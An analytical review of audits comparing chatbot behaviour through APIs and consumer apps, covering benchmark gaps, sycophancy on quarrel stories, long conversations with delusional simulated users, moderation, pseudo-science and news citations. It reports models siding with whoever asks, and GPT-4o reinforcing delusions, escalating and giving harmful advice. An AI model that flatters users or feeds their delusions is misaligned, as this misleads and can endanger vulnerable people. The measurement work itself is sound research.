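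Wang and colleagues compared the API and the app on 63 combinations of seven systems and nine tests. The API scored higher in 52, the app scored higher in seven, and there was no difference in four. They tested each combination separately, with a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, and found 42 significant differences, 40 of which favoured the API.

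Both significant differences in the app's favour came from GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 91.3% on HellaSwag in the app against 88.3% through the API, and 93.9% on BBQ against 91.5%. It also scored 3 points higher in the app on AITA, though this narrowly missed significance. The app scored higher in four other cells: Haiku on WinoGrande and ARC, one Gemini mode on MMLU, and the other Gemini mode on HellaSwag. These differences ranged from 0.2 to 1.7 points and could well be noise. GPT 5.3 Instant also scored 8.7 points lower in the app on TruthfulQA and 7.4 lower on WinoGrande, so subtracting a fixed amount from its API scores would not correct them.

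The count of 42 depends somewhat on the method. The per-cell regressions treat the five answers to a question as largely separate evidence, which can make a gap look more certain than it is. For GPT 5.3 Instant on MMLU, the gap was 2.8 points. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 1.2 points in the regression but 2.4 when calculated from the spread between the five runs, which is almost as large as the gap. Most of the bigger gaps would be counted under either method.

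### Sycophancy in the app

The AITA test is named after "Am I The Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The audit used 100 posts in which the forum had sided with the poster. Each comes with a flipped version that tells the story from the other side, so that the poster is now at fault. If the question about the cancelled holiday were in the set, its flipped version might read "I cancelled our holiday and my sister called me selfish. Was I wrong?"

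The audit counts a pair as sycophantic if the model clears the poster both times, which a model that judges the conflict itself should not do. The score is the share of pairs where this didn't happen. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app, the largest gap in the audit. It therefore sided with whoever was asking in 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the app. An auditor who used only the API would report about half the rate in the app.

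| System | Sided with both posters, API (%) | Sided with both posters, app (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2 | 33.2 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4 | 29.4 |

Six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, by 8 to 28 points. The pattern held across three companies, so one odd product setting is unlikely to explain it.

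The measure is coarser than its name suggests. A model that blamed every poster would get a perfect score, and so would one that always said everybody was at fault. If the apps only make a model gentler, so that "everyone was a bit wrong" becomes "you were fine", the score would fall just as it would if the model had become more eager to please. The two would feel much the same to someone asking about a quarrel with a sister, but they are different causes, and the published scores can't separate them.

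### Two systems that swap places

A ranking can survive a gap if every system drops by about the same amount. Wang and colleagues tested this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings. If *d* is the difference between a system's position in the API ranking and its position in the app ranking, and *n* is the number of systems, then without ties

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

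Spearman's *ρ* is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On AITA, GPT 5.3 Instant moves from last place in the API ranking to third in the app, so its squared rank difference, *d*², is 16. Gemini 3 Flash Fast drops from second to fifth, which adds 9. Sonnet, Haiku and GPT 5.4 Thinking each move by one place, which adds 3. The total is 28, so with seven systems *ρ* = 1 − 168/336 = 0.5.

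The average correlation over the nine tests was 0.52, which may overstate the problem for leaderboards because it combines tests with closely bunched scores and tests with widely spread ones. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.07, and the seven API scores all lay between 97.9% and 99.1%. The best and worst systems were about three questions apart out of 237, so a few errors could reorder the whole list, and a second API run might reorder it too. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. AITA is the most worrying case because its API scores were well spread out, from 67.6% to 86.6%, and the order still changed a good deal.

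On the BBQ bias test, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking swapped places between the API and the app. Each BBQ item has a short story, a question about it and three possible answers. Two answers name a person or group, and the third is "Not enough information". In an invented example, a banker and a cleaner were both near the till when money went missing, and the question is who took it. A model that picks the cleaner is relying on a stereotype.

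On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). A buyer who used the API scores to choose the less biased model for ChatGPT would have picked the one that did worse there. But the API lead is less than three questions out of 200, and the app lead is about six. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues ran BBQ with GPT 5.3 Instant from three ChatGPT accounts and got 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a gap between accounts as large as GPT 5.3's lead in the app. The reversal might be real, but it is a weak basis for choosing either model.

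They report another reversal on WinoGrande. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% in the app. Haiku's lead in the app amounts to less than one question, so the more important change is the disappearance of Sonnet's 5-point lead, a margin that might persuade someone to pay for the bigger model.

### Asking the same question twice

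The app's answers were also less consistent. *Test-retest agreement* is the chance that two runs of the same question by the same route are both right or both wrong. Five runs make ten possible pairs. If a system is right in four of the five runs, six of the ten pairs agree, so its agreement is 60%. A system that is always right or always wrong gets 100%, so the measure reflects consistency rather than accuracy.

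Average agreement, meaning how often a repeated question stayed right or stayed wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the app, a gap of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.4). Agreement was lower in the app for all seven systems, but most of the difference came from ChatGPT. It fell by 5.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 for GPT 5.3 Instant, compared with an average of about 1 point for the five Claude and Gemini systems. Testing ChatGPT through the app probably requires more repeats than testing the same model through the API.

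The most striking case is GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where accuracy fell from 94.0% through the API to 75.0% in the app, and agreement fell from 95.9% to 77.5%. If the app had always missed the same quarter of the sentences, agreement would have stayed near 100%. If it had had a 75% chance of being right on each sentence, agreement would have been 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%. The actual figure lies between these, so the app got some sentences consistently wrong and answered others inconsistently.

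The gap between the app and the API also varied greatly from run to run. The reported standard error across the five runs is 4.9 points, which implies that the gap in a single run was typically about 11 points above or below the average. The app could have served different settings at different times, though the variation doesn't prove it. All five runs took place on 8 March, three days after the date in the API model's identifier, and OpenAI may still have been adjusting the version in ChatGPT.

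A difference in reasoning effort, the obvious explanation, can't easily account for the whole drop. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT 5.4 through the API with reasoning turned off, and it scored 85.4% on WinoGrande. That would explain less than half of the fall from 94.0% to 75.0%.

This one cell also supports one of the paper's most quotable claims, that moving from the API to the app can lower scores as much as going back a full model generation. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the average gap between API and app was 5.0 points. The average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, both run through the API without reasoning, was 4.5 points. But the 4.5 is an average of absolute differences, which ignores whether the newer model did better or worse. GPT 5.4 scored lower than GPT 5.3 on eight of the nine tests and 1.3 points lower on average, with its only gain being 14.4 points on AITA. Going back a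 generation would therefore have improved the score on most of these tests. Without WinoGrande, the gap between API and app shrinks to 3.3 points and the difference between versions to about 4.0, so the difference between versions becomes the larger of the two. It's fair to say that the choice between API and app can matter about as much as the choice between two neighbouring versions, but comparing the move to the app to a model "downgrade" is misleading.

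### Other explanations for the gap

Wang and colleagues could match checkpoints only approximately, so part of the gap between API and app scores may come from different weights. The comparison can still show whether an API score predicts what ChatGPT users get, but it can't isolate the effect of the app's instructions on a model. Wang and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any single layer. They added circulated system prompts and varied the settings in the API, but this did not reliably reproduce the app's scores.

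Reasoning settings raise a similar difficulty. For the Gemini systems, the audit paired the app's Fast mode with a low thinking level in the API and its Thinking mode with a high one. Its list of matched models gives no such setting for GPT 5.4 or the Claude models. GPT 5.4's API scores were well above its scores with reasoning off, so it evidently did some reasoning there, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did as much as in the app.

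Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of routing in three ways. First, they compared BBQ scores from three accounts for each of four systems and found no statistically significant differences. They then compared their main app runs on BBQ with runs that sent each question as a separate request. Haiku scored 84.0% in the main runs and 83.1% with separate requests, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% and 93.7%. Finally, they checked whether more than 50,000 replies varied with the hour or the day of the week, and found that these explained at most about 0.1% of the variation.

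These checks make large routing effects less likely for the systems they covered, but they could miss effects as small as the average BBQ gap of 2.2 points. With about 600 answers per account, the confidence interval around an account's score is often 4 or 5 points wide. GPT 5.4 Thinking, which had the largest and least stable gap, was not included in the account or request checks. Those checks also did not cover AITA or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest.

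The paper's appendix also raises two unresolved problems. According to the main text, every question went into a new chat, but the appendix describes the main BBQ runs as one continuing session in which later questions arrived with the earlier conversation. A comparison with separate requests suggests that this made little difference for Haiku and GPT 5.3 Instant, at least on BBQ, but the other systems had no such comparison. More strangely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an app score of 93.1% on BBQ in the main results but 83.5% to 84.1% in the check across accounts, almost the same as Haiku. The cause could be a labelling mistake, a failure to select the right model in the app, or a real change in what the app served. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. At about 9 points, it is larger than most of the gaps in the study, so it should be resolved before anyone relies on the Sonnet figures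 for BBQ.

The results may not hold for free users, because the ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, which OpenAI sells to organisations, and the Claude and Gemini accounts were on individual paid plans. Wang and colleagues advise against using their data to compare the three companies because the plans were mixed.

Few people use a chatbot the way these tests do. Each ARC question came after 25 solved examples, and most of the multiple-choice prompts ended with the word "Answer:". App instructions are written for conversation, and telling a model to be helpful and explain itself may interfere when the task is to produce a single letter. If so, the gaps on ARC or WinoGrande are weak evidence about ordinary chats, where the differences might be larger or smaller. AITA is closest to what people really ask and has the largest gap, but a single test of 100 pairs can't establish that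 natural questions produce larger gaps between the API and the app.

The 858 ability questions come from Metabench, a selection of the items that best distinguish between models. A small disturbance is probably most likely to flip the answer on questions near the edge of a model's ability, so the gap on the full 28,659 questions might be smaller. Wang and colleagues present their results as differences on a fixed set of questions and make no claim about full-benchmark scores.

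### Replications so far

No independent team seems to have repeated the audit yet, and published criticism of it is hard to find, which is unsurprising for a paper about a month old. When Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues wrote *LLM Spirals of Delusion* in April 2026, they knew of no earlier study that had directly compared a chat interface with its API. The closest study they cite audited dialect bias in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and compared it with a copy the researchers had built from the GPT-4o mini API.

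Wang and colleagues have released their collection software, so another team could use it instead of building its own, though it would still face the usual costs and restrictions of testing through the apps. The models behind the apps have changed since May, so the team would be testing whether the pattern holds for newer systems, which is arguably more useful than an exact repeat.

The extra engineering work may keep replications rare. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that auditing a chat interface saved some money compared with the API but took extra engineering to keep data collection stable, even over a short period. The paper proposes that developers and governments provide stable test facilities for both the API and the chat interface. Such facilities hardly exist at the scale that independent auditors would need.

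## Audits of conversation, moderation, personality scores and news sources

Most questions in the benchmark audit by Wang and colleagues had one correct answer, and each stood alone. People also use chatbots for long personal conversations, sensitive questions and news. A few studies have compared the API with the app for these uses. Most are smaller than the benchmark audit and their scoring relies more on judgement, so the size of a gap can depend heavily on who did the scoring.

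### Long conversations about delusions

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues tested how ChatGPT treats a user who is drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They took 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, a benchmark by co-author Sam Paech. In five, the user shows signs of mania or psychosis. In one of these, he says lifts keep stopping at the floor he was thinking of. Another five raise conspiracy theories, and four are more open-ended, such as a question about what the brain's magnetic fields are for. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2 then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers instructed it to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to take the conversation there itself.

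The team ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, for a total of 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand, using new Plus accounts and temporary chats. For the API, the team used the "chat-latest" version of each model, which should have the same weights as the app version, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers.

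Two research assistants marked four negative behaviours in each reply (reinforcing a delusion, escalating the drama, flattery and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming things down, redirecting to something safer and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several. A reply with one moderate case of delusion reinforcement and one mild case of flattery would score 2 + 1 = 3 on the negative side. The published scores are averages per reply.

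| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
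| Help referral | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. Its API negative score of 12.70 is equivalent to about six moderate instances of negative behaviour per reply. In the app, delusion reinforcement and escalation were more than 40% lower, but sycophancy was almost the same. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, with slightly more negative behaviour and clearly less positive behaviour.

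Each column covers only 14 conversations. GPT-4o's gap of 5.3 points in negative behaviour is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5's gap of 0.31 is less than half its standard error. Even the drop in GPT-5's positive behaviour, from 5.05 to 3.22, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance if the conversations are treated as independent. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap for GPT-4o but weak evidence of any gap for GPT-5.

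Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost never suggested outside help through the API and sometimes did in the app. They report 40 times as many referrals in the app, which matches their table but is less reliable, because the API score of 0.02 amounts to a few mentions in 280 replies and the app score of 0.81 has a standard error of 0.37. A few conversations with many referrals probably account for much of the app score. In the same table, GPT-4o through the API showed about one-eleventh as much positive behaviour as GPT-5 in the app. They write that it was about one-eighth, which is the ratio to GPT-4o in the app.

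A researcher with only the API results would have ranked the two models correctly but overestimated the improvement. GPT-4o's negative score was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times in the app.

### How the GPT-4o gap closed

The gap between GPT-4o's behaviour through the API and in the app shrank as conversations went on. Through the API, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated from the start. In the app it began more carefully, but after about turn 15 it was behaving just as badly. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app recommended professional help during the first five turns, then escalated rapidly after about the seventh. Its referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end. A test of only the first five turns would therefore have found a large gap for GPT-4o that had almost disappeared by turns 15 to 20.

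Nobody has established the cause. Instructions at the start of an app conversation might lose influence as the conversation gets longer. Routing might also play a part. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that this happens in the API. Some of the safer replies labelled "GPT-4o" in the app could therefore have come from a different model. But routing would not easily explain why the app's replies got worse, because a router should step in more often as a conversation gets wilder.

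The two routes also shared only their opening message. Kimi K2 wrote each later user message in response to the previous reply, so a cautious reply could calm the simulated user and leave the model with less to escalate. The scores reflect the whole exchange, which is close to what a real user would experience but makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the model's own behaviour on any given turn.

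The graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 across the eight behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. The team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for whether a reply contained a referral to help, but only 0.20 for sycophancy and 0.13 for harmful advice. If both graders flagged half of all replies, a kappa of 0.20 would mean agreement on 60% of them, compared with 50% from tossing coins. The sycophancy rows are therefore much less reliable than the help referral row. Graders often marked the same passage under different headings, for example as delusion reinforcement instead of escalation, which is a reason to trust the totals more than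 the individual behaviours. GPT-5 also graded every reply, and the main results came out the same whichever grader the team used.

The scoring can also reward odd behaviour. In one GPT-5 conversation, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital, apparently while still typing. GPT-5 responded positively throughout and didn't question any of it.

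The study covers conversations with memory switched off, and suggests that memory would probably make delusion reinforcement worse. The conversations ran for twenty turns, far fewer than many users have in one sitting. The results also depend on when the tests were run, since GPT-5's API endpoint had behaved very differently two months earlier.

### Moderation of sensitive statements

Lipphardt and colleagues compared how often the API and the app hold back or hedge on sensitive subjects. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once in the app, and collected 400 replies. The statements covered religion, political ideology, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and drugs, with 20 on each. They ranged from a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a country's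 leader.

Four judges assessed the replies. Two of the researchers worked together as one judge. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each compared the two replies to a statement and decided whether one was more moderated, both were equally moderated or neither was moderated. The fourth was a version of DeBERTa, a smaller language model, that the team had trained to classify single replies as moderated or not.

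The abstract gives moderation rates, as judged by GPT-4o, of 18% for both apps, 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. Each figure is the share of pairs in which GPT-4o found that app's or API's reply more moderated than the other, so it excludes pairs it judged equally moderated. The paper's overall rates for each app and API are much higher.

| Judge | Gemini API (%) | Gemini app (%) | Gap (points) | ChatGPT API (%) | ChatGPT app (%) | Gap (points) |
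| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges | 55 | 57 | +2 | 58 | 60 | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 84 | +9 | 69 | 74 | +5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 81 | +36 | 13 | 86 | +73 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 89 | 78 | −11 | 26 | 86 | +60 |

The gap for ChatGPT could be 2 or 73 points, depending on the judge, and the classifier reverses the gap for Gemini. The paper's averages of the classifier's results over both products (82% in the app, 58% through the API) don't show this reversal.

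The human judgments are weak evidence that the app and API replies were moderated differently. The human judges found Gemini's app reply more moderated in six pairs and its API reply more moderated in four. For ChatGPT the split was three to one. GPT-4o's judgments for Gemini split 18 to 9, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Only Claude and the classifier found large gaps, and Claude chose the same category as the human judges in 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

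Part of the spread comes from the scoring rule. If Claude judged both replies in a pair to be moderated but the app's more so, the API reply counted as unmoderated. Claude judged the ChatGPT app's reply more moderated in 78 pairs, so this rule probably explains much of the API's low rate of 13%.

The judges also disagreed about what moderation is. In 54% of the cases where they disagreed most, the reply gave substantive information along with cautions. When Lipphardt and colleagues asked about depictions of the prophet, Gemini's API gave detailed history, while its app added prominent warnings about religious sensitivities. People may differ on whether such warnings are moderation or politeness.

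Gemini's replies were longer through the API, averaging 2,333 characters against 1,746 in the app, while ChatGPT's were longer in the app, averaging 2,752 against 1,389 through the API. For both products, the classifier found more moderation in the route with the longer replies. This might be a coincidence, but longer replies have more room for caveats, and a classifier that reacts to caveats would produce this pattern. Claude's judgements fit this explanation less well, because Claude found Gemini's shorter app replies more moderated.

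The design also limits the comparison. The researchers began every request with the same two sentences, describing the model as an expert at responding to statements. They put these sentences in the system prompt in the API and at the start of the user's message in the app. The API condition therefore wasn't a bare call, and the same words had more authority in the API than in the app. If the team called OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5 through the API, they may also have tested a different snapshot from the one in ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered separately as "gpt-5-chat-latest". They collected only one reply per statement through each route, so a difference between routes can't be separated from ordinary variation between replies. They included no harmless statements for comparison.

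Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the companies run a two-tier system, in which people who can program get less filtered information. The results from their human judges don't support so strong a claim. The API also filters some content. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as another judge, but for safety reasons its API blocked every attempt to rate the moderation of replies.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats the ChatGPT app as a model plus a filter. It assumes that app users see a reply only if OpenAI's moderation system does not flag the content, so an auditor can approximate the app by calling the model and then the moderation service, both available through OpenAI's API. This method captures blocked replies but would miss softer changes, such as added warnings, which account for most of the hard cases in the paired study.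 For DeepSeek, the researchers found in informal experiments that the API reproduced the web chatbot, so they monitored only the API. They give no figures for the comparison, but the finding is plausible because DeepSeek had adjusted its API's default temperature to match its app.

### Pseudo-science, politics and medicine

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scores chatbots on how far they validate pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning more acceptance. The gap between API and app scores can change sign from one model to another, and within a few months for the same model name.

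In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In February 2026, it scored 75.0 through the API but only 5.5 on the web. Thirteen of the fifteen web runs scored 0 and the other two scored 40 and 42, so the average doesn't represent any actual reply. A web user in February would most likely have received a flat rejection and might occasionally have seen partial agreement.

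Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, scoring 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web in February 2026. An older model, Grok 4, scored 24.2 through the API and 33.7 on the web. This gap is less certain because individual runs ranged from 10 to 40 on one route and from 20 to 65 on the other. In an earlier round, GPT-4.1 accepted less on the web than through the API.

There seems to be no published study that puts the same election or medical questions through both the app and the API, though a gap could do particular harm in those areas. The closest for politics is the moderation study's set of 20 statements on political ideology. GPT-4o judged Gemini's app more moderated than its API twice as often as the reverse, but with only 20 statements that ratio can depend on a few replies. One reason to expect a difference in medicine is that a bare API call lacks the instruction about children's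 doses in Anthropic's app prompt. An auditor could test that instruction's effect with a few hundred dosing questions.

### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers give language models the questionnaires that psychologists use on people. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such questionnaires, all in Russian, to 22 models through the API. They also asked 15 Russian-speaking volunteers to complete the questionnaires themselves and then give them to their usual chatbots.

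An appendix to the paper by Fedorinina and colleagues compares the models' API answers with their app answers. Through the API, the models scored clearly lower on the aggression and hostility indexes of the Buss-Durkee Hostility Inventory, a 1957 questionnaire, and also scored lower for suspicion and verbal hostility. This surprised the researchers, who had expected stronger safety restrictions in the apps. The paper shows the size of these differences only in charts.

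The comparison has several problems:

- The app answers came from people's own accounts, which they had used for more than six months and which had memory features. The API answers had no user behind them.
- The prompts differed. In the API, the prompt asked the model to give the first answer that came to mind. In the app, it asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's state.
- Fedorinina and colleagues describe the comparison as covering the same seven models, but two of the app models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, are missing from their list of API models.
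- Fifteen volunteers spread over seven models is about two people per model, with one run of each questionnaire.
- The aggression and hostility indexes were among the less stable scores in the API runs, so some of the gap could be noise.

Even a well-controlled gap would be hard to interpret. The inventory includes items on matters such as resentment and losing one's temper, and a model has no life in which it could do either. The prompt on both routes also describes the model as a human taking a psychological questionnaire, so the answers show what kind of person the model portrays under that instruction. Fedorinina and colleagues use "psychological profile" as shorthand for patterns in the answers, and they acknowledge that nobody has established whether such scales are valid for language models. When they prompted the models to explain their choices, one response was that the model had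 no real self on which to base a preference and so always chose the same option.

An app with memory may imitate its user's personality. For all 15 volunteers, the person's scores on 40 scales correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.88. If the chatbots were partly imitating their users, some of the extra hostility in the app could be the users' own. But the correlation could also arise without imitation if nearly everybody, human or model, scores high on the same scales and low on the same others, because any person's profile would then resemble any chatbot's. Researchers should be able to check this with the released data by comparing each chatbot with the other 14 volunteers as well as with its own user.

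A questionnaire score also doesn't show whether a model will be hostile. Fedorinina and colleagues did not check the scores against how the models behave in conversation, so the appendix is at most a reason to test whether the apps are ruder than the API in practice.

### Which news outlets ChatGPT cites

An app and an API can also point users to different sources. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, from the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, examined this for news in German-speaking countries. The Decoder reported that they collected more than 24,000 answers from ChatGPT's web interface and API over five weeks. Half of the comparison used ordinary requests for news, and the other half asked for a diverse range of sources.

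| Measure | API | Web interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References to welt.de and bild.de | 2% | about 13% |
| Rank of welt.de among all sources | 61st | 1st |
| Rank of bild.de among all sources | 158th | 5th |
| Public broadcasters' share of sources | 12.2% | 34.6% |
| Overlap with the top German media | 27.3% | 45.5% |

Axel Springer, which owns welt.de and bild.de, has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. According to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI's chief operating officer presented the deal as a way to give people real-time news through its tools. The API relied more on little-known sites and on encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia. Encyclopedic sources made up almost 15% of its citations.

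*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* reports the same comparison, and its abstract describes a higher presence of licensed outlets on the web. The cause is uncertain because the web interface also favoured popular outlets in general, and these two are well known in Germany. Axel Springer's share was 6.5 times as large on the web as through the API, while the public broadcasters' share was 2.8 times as large. This fits a special boost for the licensed publisher but doesn't prove one. A better test would compare licensed outlets with unlicensed ones that have similar audiences.

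The difference could also come from search rather than the language model. ChatGPT's web interface may search the web differently from the API, or more often, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. The overlap figures also call for some caution, because 45.5% and 27.3% match five and three outlets out of eleven, so the gap may be just two outlets.

When asked for more diversity, ChatGPT cited 1.9 times as many sites in the web interface and 1.4 times as many through the API. The added sites included news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government, and a few addresses that did not exist. The average political leaning of the cited outlets stayed close to the national average. An API study of political slant might therefore reach a fair conclusion about the average but be wrong about nearly every outlet that German users see.

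### Why no single correction factor works

If the app always differed from the API by the same proportion, researchers could keep testing through the API and multiply their results by a constant. The table below lists the factors calculated from the scores in these audits and from two scores on the sycophancy test in the benchmark audit. On every measure, a lower score means less of the behaviour.

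| Behaviour | Model | App score ÷ API score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative behaviour in delusional conversations | GPT-4o | 0.58 |
| Negative behaviour in delusional conversations | GPT-5 | 1.16 |
| Siding with both people in a quarrel | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.04 |
| Siding with both people in a quarrel | GPT 5.3 Instant | 0.91 |
| Acceptance of pseudo-science | Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 2.38 |
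| Acceptance of pseudo-science | Grok 4.1 Fast, November 2025 | 0.96 |
| Acceptance of pseudo-science | Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 0.07 |
| Moderation, human judges | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 |
| Moderation, Claude as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.80 |

The app was more cautious than the API for GPT-4o in delusional conversations and for Grok 4.1 Fast on pseudo-science in February 2026. Some judges also found the app more cautious on sensitive statements. The app was less cautious for Gemini 3 Pro on pseudo-science and for most models in quarrels. For GPT-5, the difference in delusional conversations was too small to tell which was more cautious.

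A factor for converting one model's API score to its app score does not work for another model. Multiplying GPT-5's API score of 1.95 by GPT-4o's factor predicts an app score of 1.1, about half the actual 2.26. A model's factor can also become outdated, as Grok's did within three months. GPT-4o's factor depends on the number of turns in the test, and in the moderation study the factor depends on the judge.

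"Caution" also covers behaviours that may not change together. App instructions that ask for warmth and concern might lead a model to suggest professional help more often, and also to tell a user that she did nothing wrong by calling her sister selfish. An auditor would record the first behaviour as safer and the second as more sycophantic, although the same instruction caused both. No study has tested this mechanism, but it would explain why an app can look better on one test and worse on another.

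Large differences between models seem to hold across the API and the app better than the scores themselves do. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin through both, so a researcher who only needed to know which model handles delusions better could have used either. An inexpensive compromise for estimating how ChatGPT's users fare is to run the full test through the API and a small sample of the same items in the app at the same time, then use the difference to correct the API scores. The correction would apply only to the model, behaviour and date tested.

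## Rebuilding the app from the API

Running even a small sample of questions in an app takes paid accounts, browser software and time to wait out rate limits. Researchers could avoid most of this if they could rebuild the app in the API by adding the company's instructions and settings to an ordinary call. Wang and colleagues tried this in their audit, but the results were often no closer to the app's than those from a call without them.

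An experiment like this has three conditions: the bare API call, the same call with a copy of the app's system prompt in front of it (the *system-prompted API*), and the app. One ratio shows how well the copy worked:

share of gap closed = (API score − prompted score) / (API score − app score)

If a model scores 90% through the API, 80% in the app and 82% through the API with the prompt added, the prompt closed 8 points of the 10-point gap, or 80%. A share above 100% means the prompt moved the score past the app's, and a negative share means it moved the score away from the app's.

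### Adding circulated prompts

Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating prompts before the same questions and reran all nine tests on five of the seven systems, for 45 combinations of system and test. They left out Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and Claude Haiku 4.5 because they considered no prompt publicly available for either. Haiku's omission is unfortunate because it had the largest sycophancy gap in the audit, and Anthropic does publish a prompt for it.

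The prompts made the API less consistent, which brought it closer to the app. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, compared with 94.8% in the app, and the remaining difference was not significant. But the prompts barely narrowed the accuracy gap between the API and the app, which Wang and colleagues report averaged 6.5 points without them and 6.4 points with them. With the prompts, the gap was still significant in 22 of the 45 combinations.

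These averages ignore the direction of each gap and are hard to reconcile with the detailed results. The 45 published gaps average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The reported figures may come from comparing the API and the app question by question, which produces larger gaps because a question that improves can't cancel out one that gets worse. The reported standard error of 0.26 points fits this explanation, since 45 gaps as scattered as these would give a standard error of about 0.65. By either calculation, the prompts did not make the API match the app noticeably better.

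The overall average of the same data makes the rebuild look successful, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. On average, the five systems scored 3.4 points lower in the app than through the bare API, but only 0.5 points lower than through the prompted API. The prompts closed more than four-fifths of the average gap by lowering scores in general, too much on some tests and too little on others.

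### Four outcomes

The prompts had very different effects on different systems and tests.

| Outcome | System and test | API (%) | Prompted API (%) | App (%) | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near match | Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 96% |
| Overshoot | Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 157% |
| Wrong direction | Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 | −79% |
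| Breakdown | GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 | −843% |

The last percentage is so extreme partly because the original gap was only 3 points. Still, a 25-point fall on a 93-question test means GPT 5.3 got about 24 more questions wrong with the prompt than without it.

The two AITA rows show how a rebuild could mislead someone studying sycophancy. Gemini sided with both people in a quarrel in 14% of pairs through the bare API, 44% with the prompt and 33% in the app. The prompt raised Gemini's rate, as the app did, but by too much. Claude Opus 4.6 sided with both people in 21% of pairs through the bare API, 12% with the prompt and 32% in the app. A researcher with only the two API results would have concluded that the app makes Opus less sycophantic, when the app made it more so.

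The prompts also didn't help predict which system would flatter least. The Spearman correlation between the five systems' AITA rankings in the API and in the app was 0 without the prompts and −0.1 with them. Five systems are too few for a precise correlation, but neither API ranking was a useful guide to the apps.

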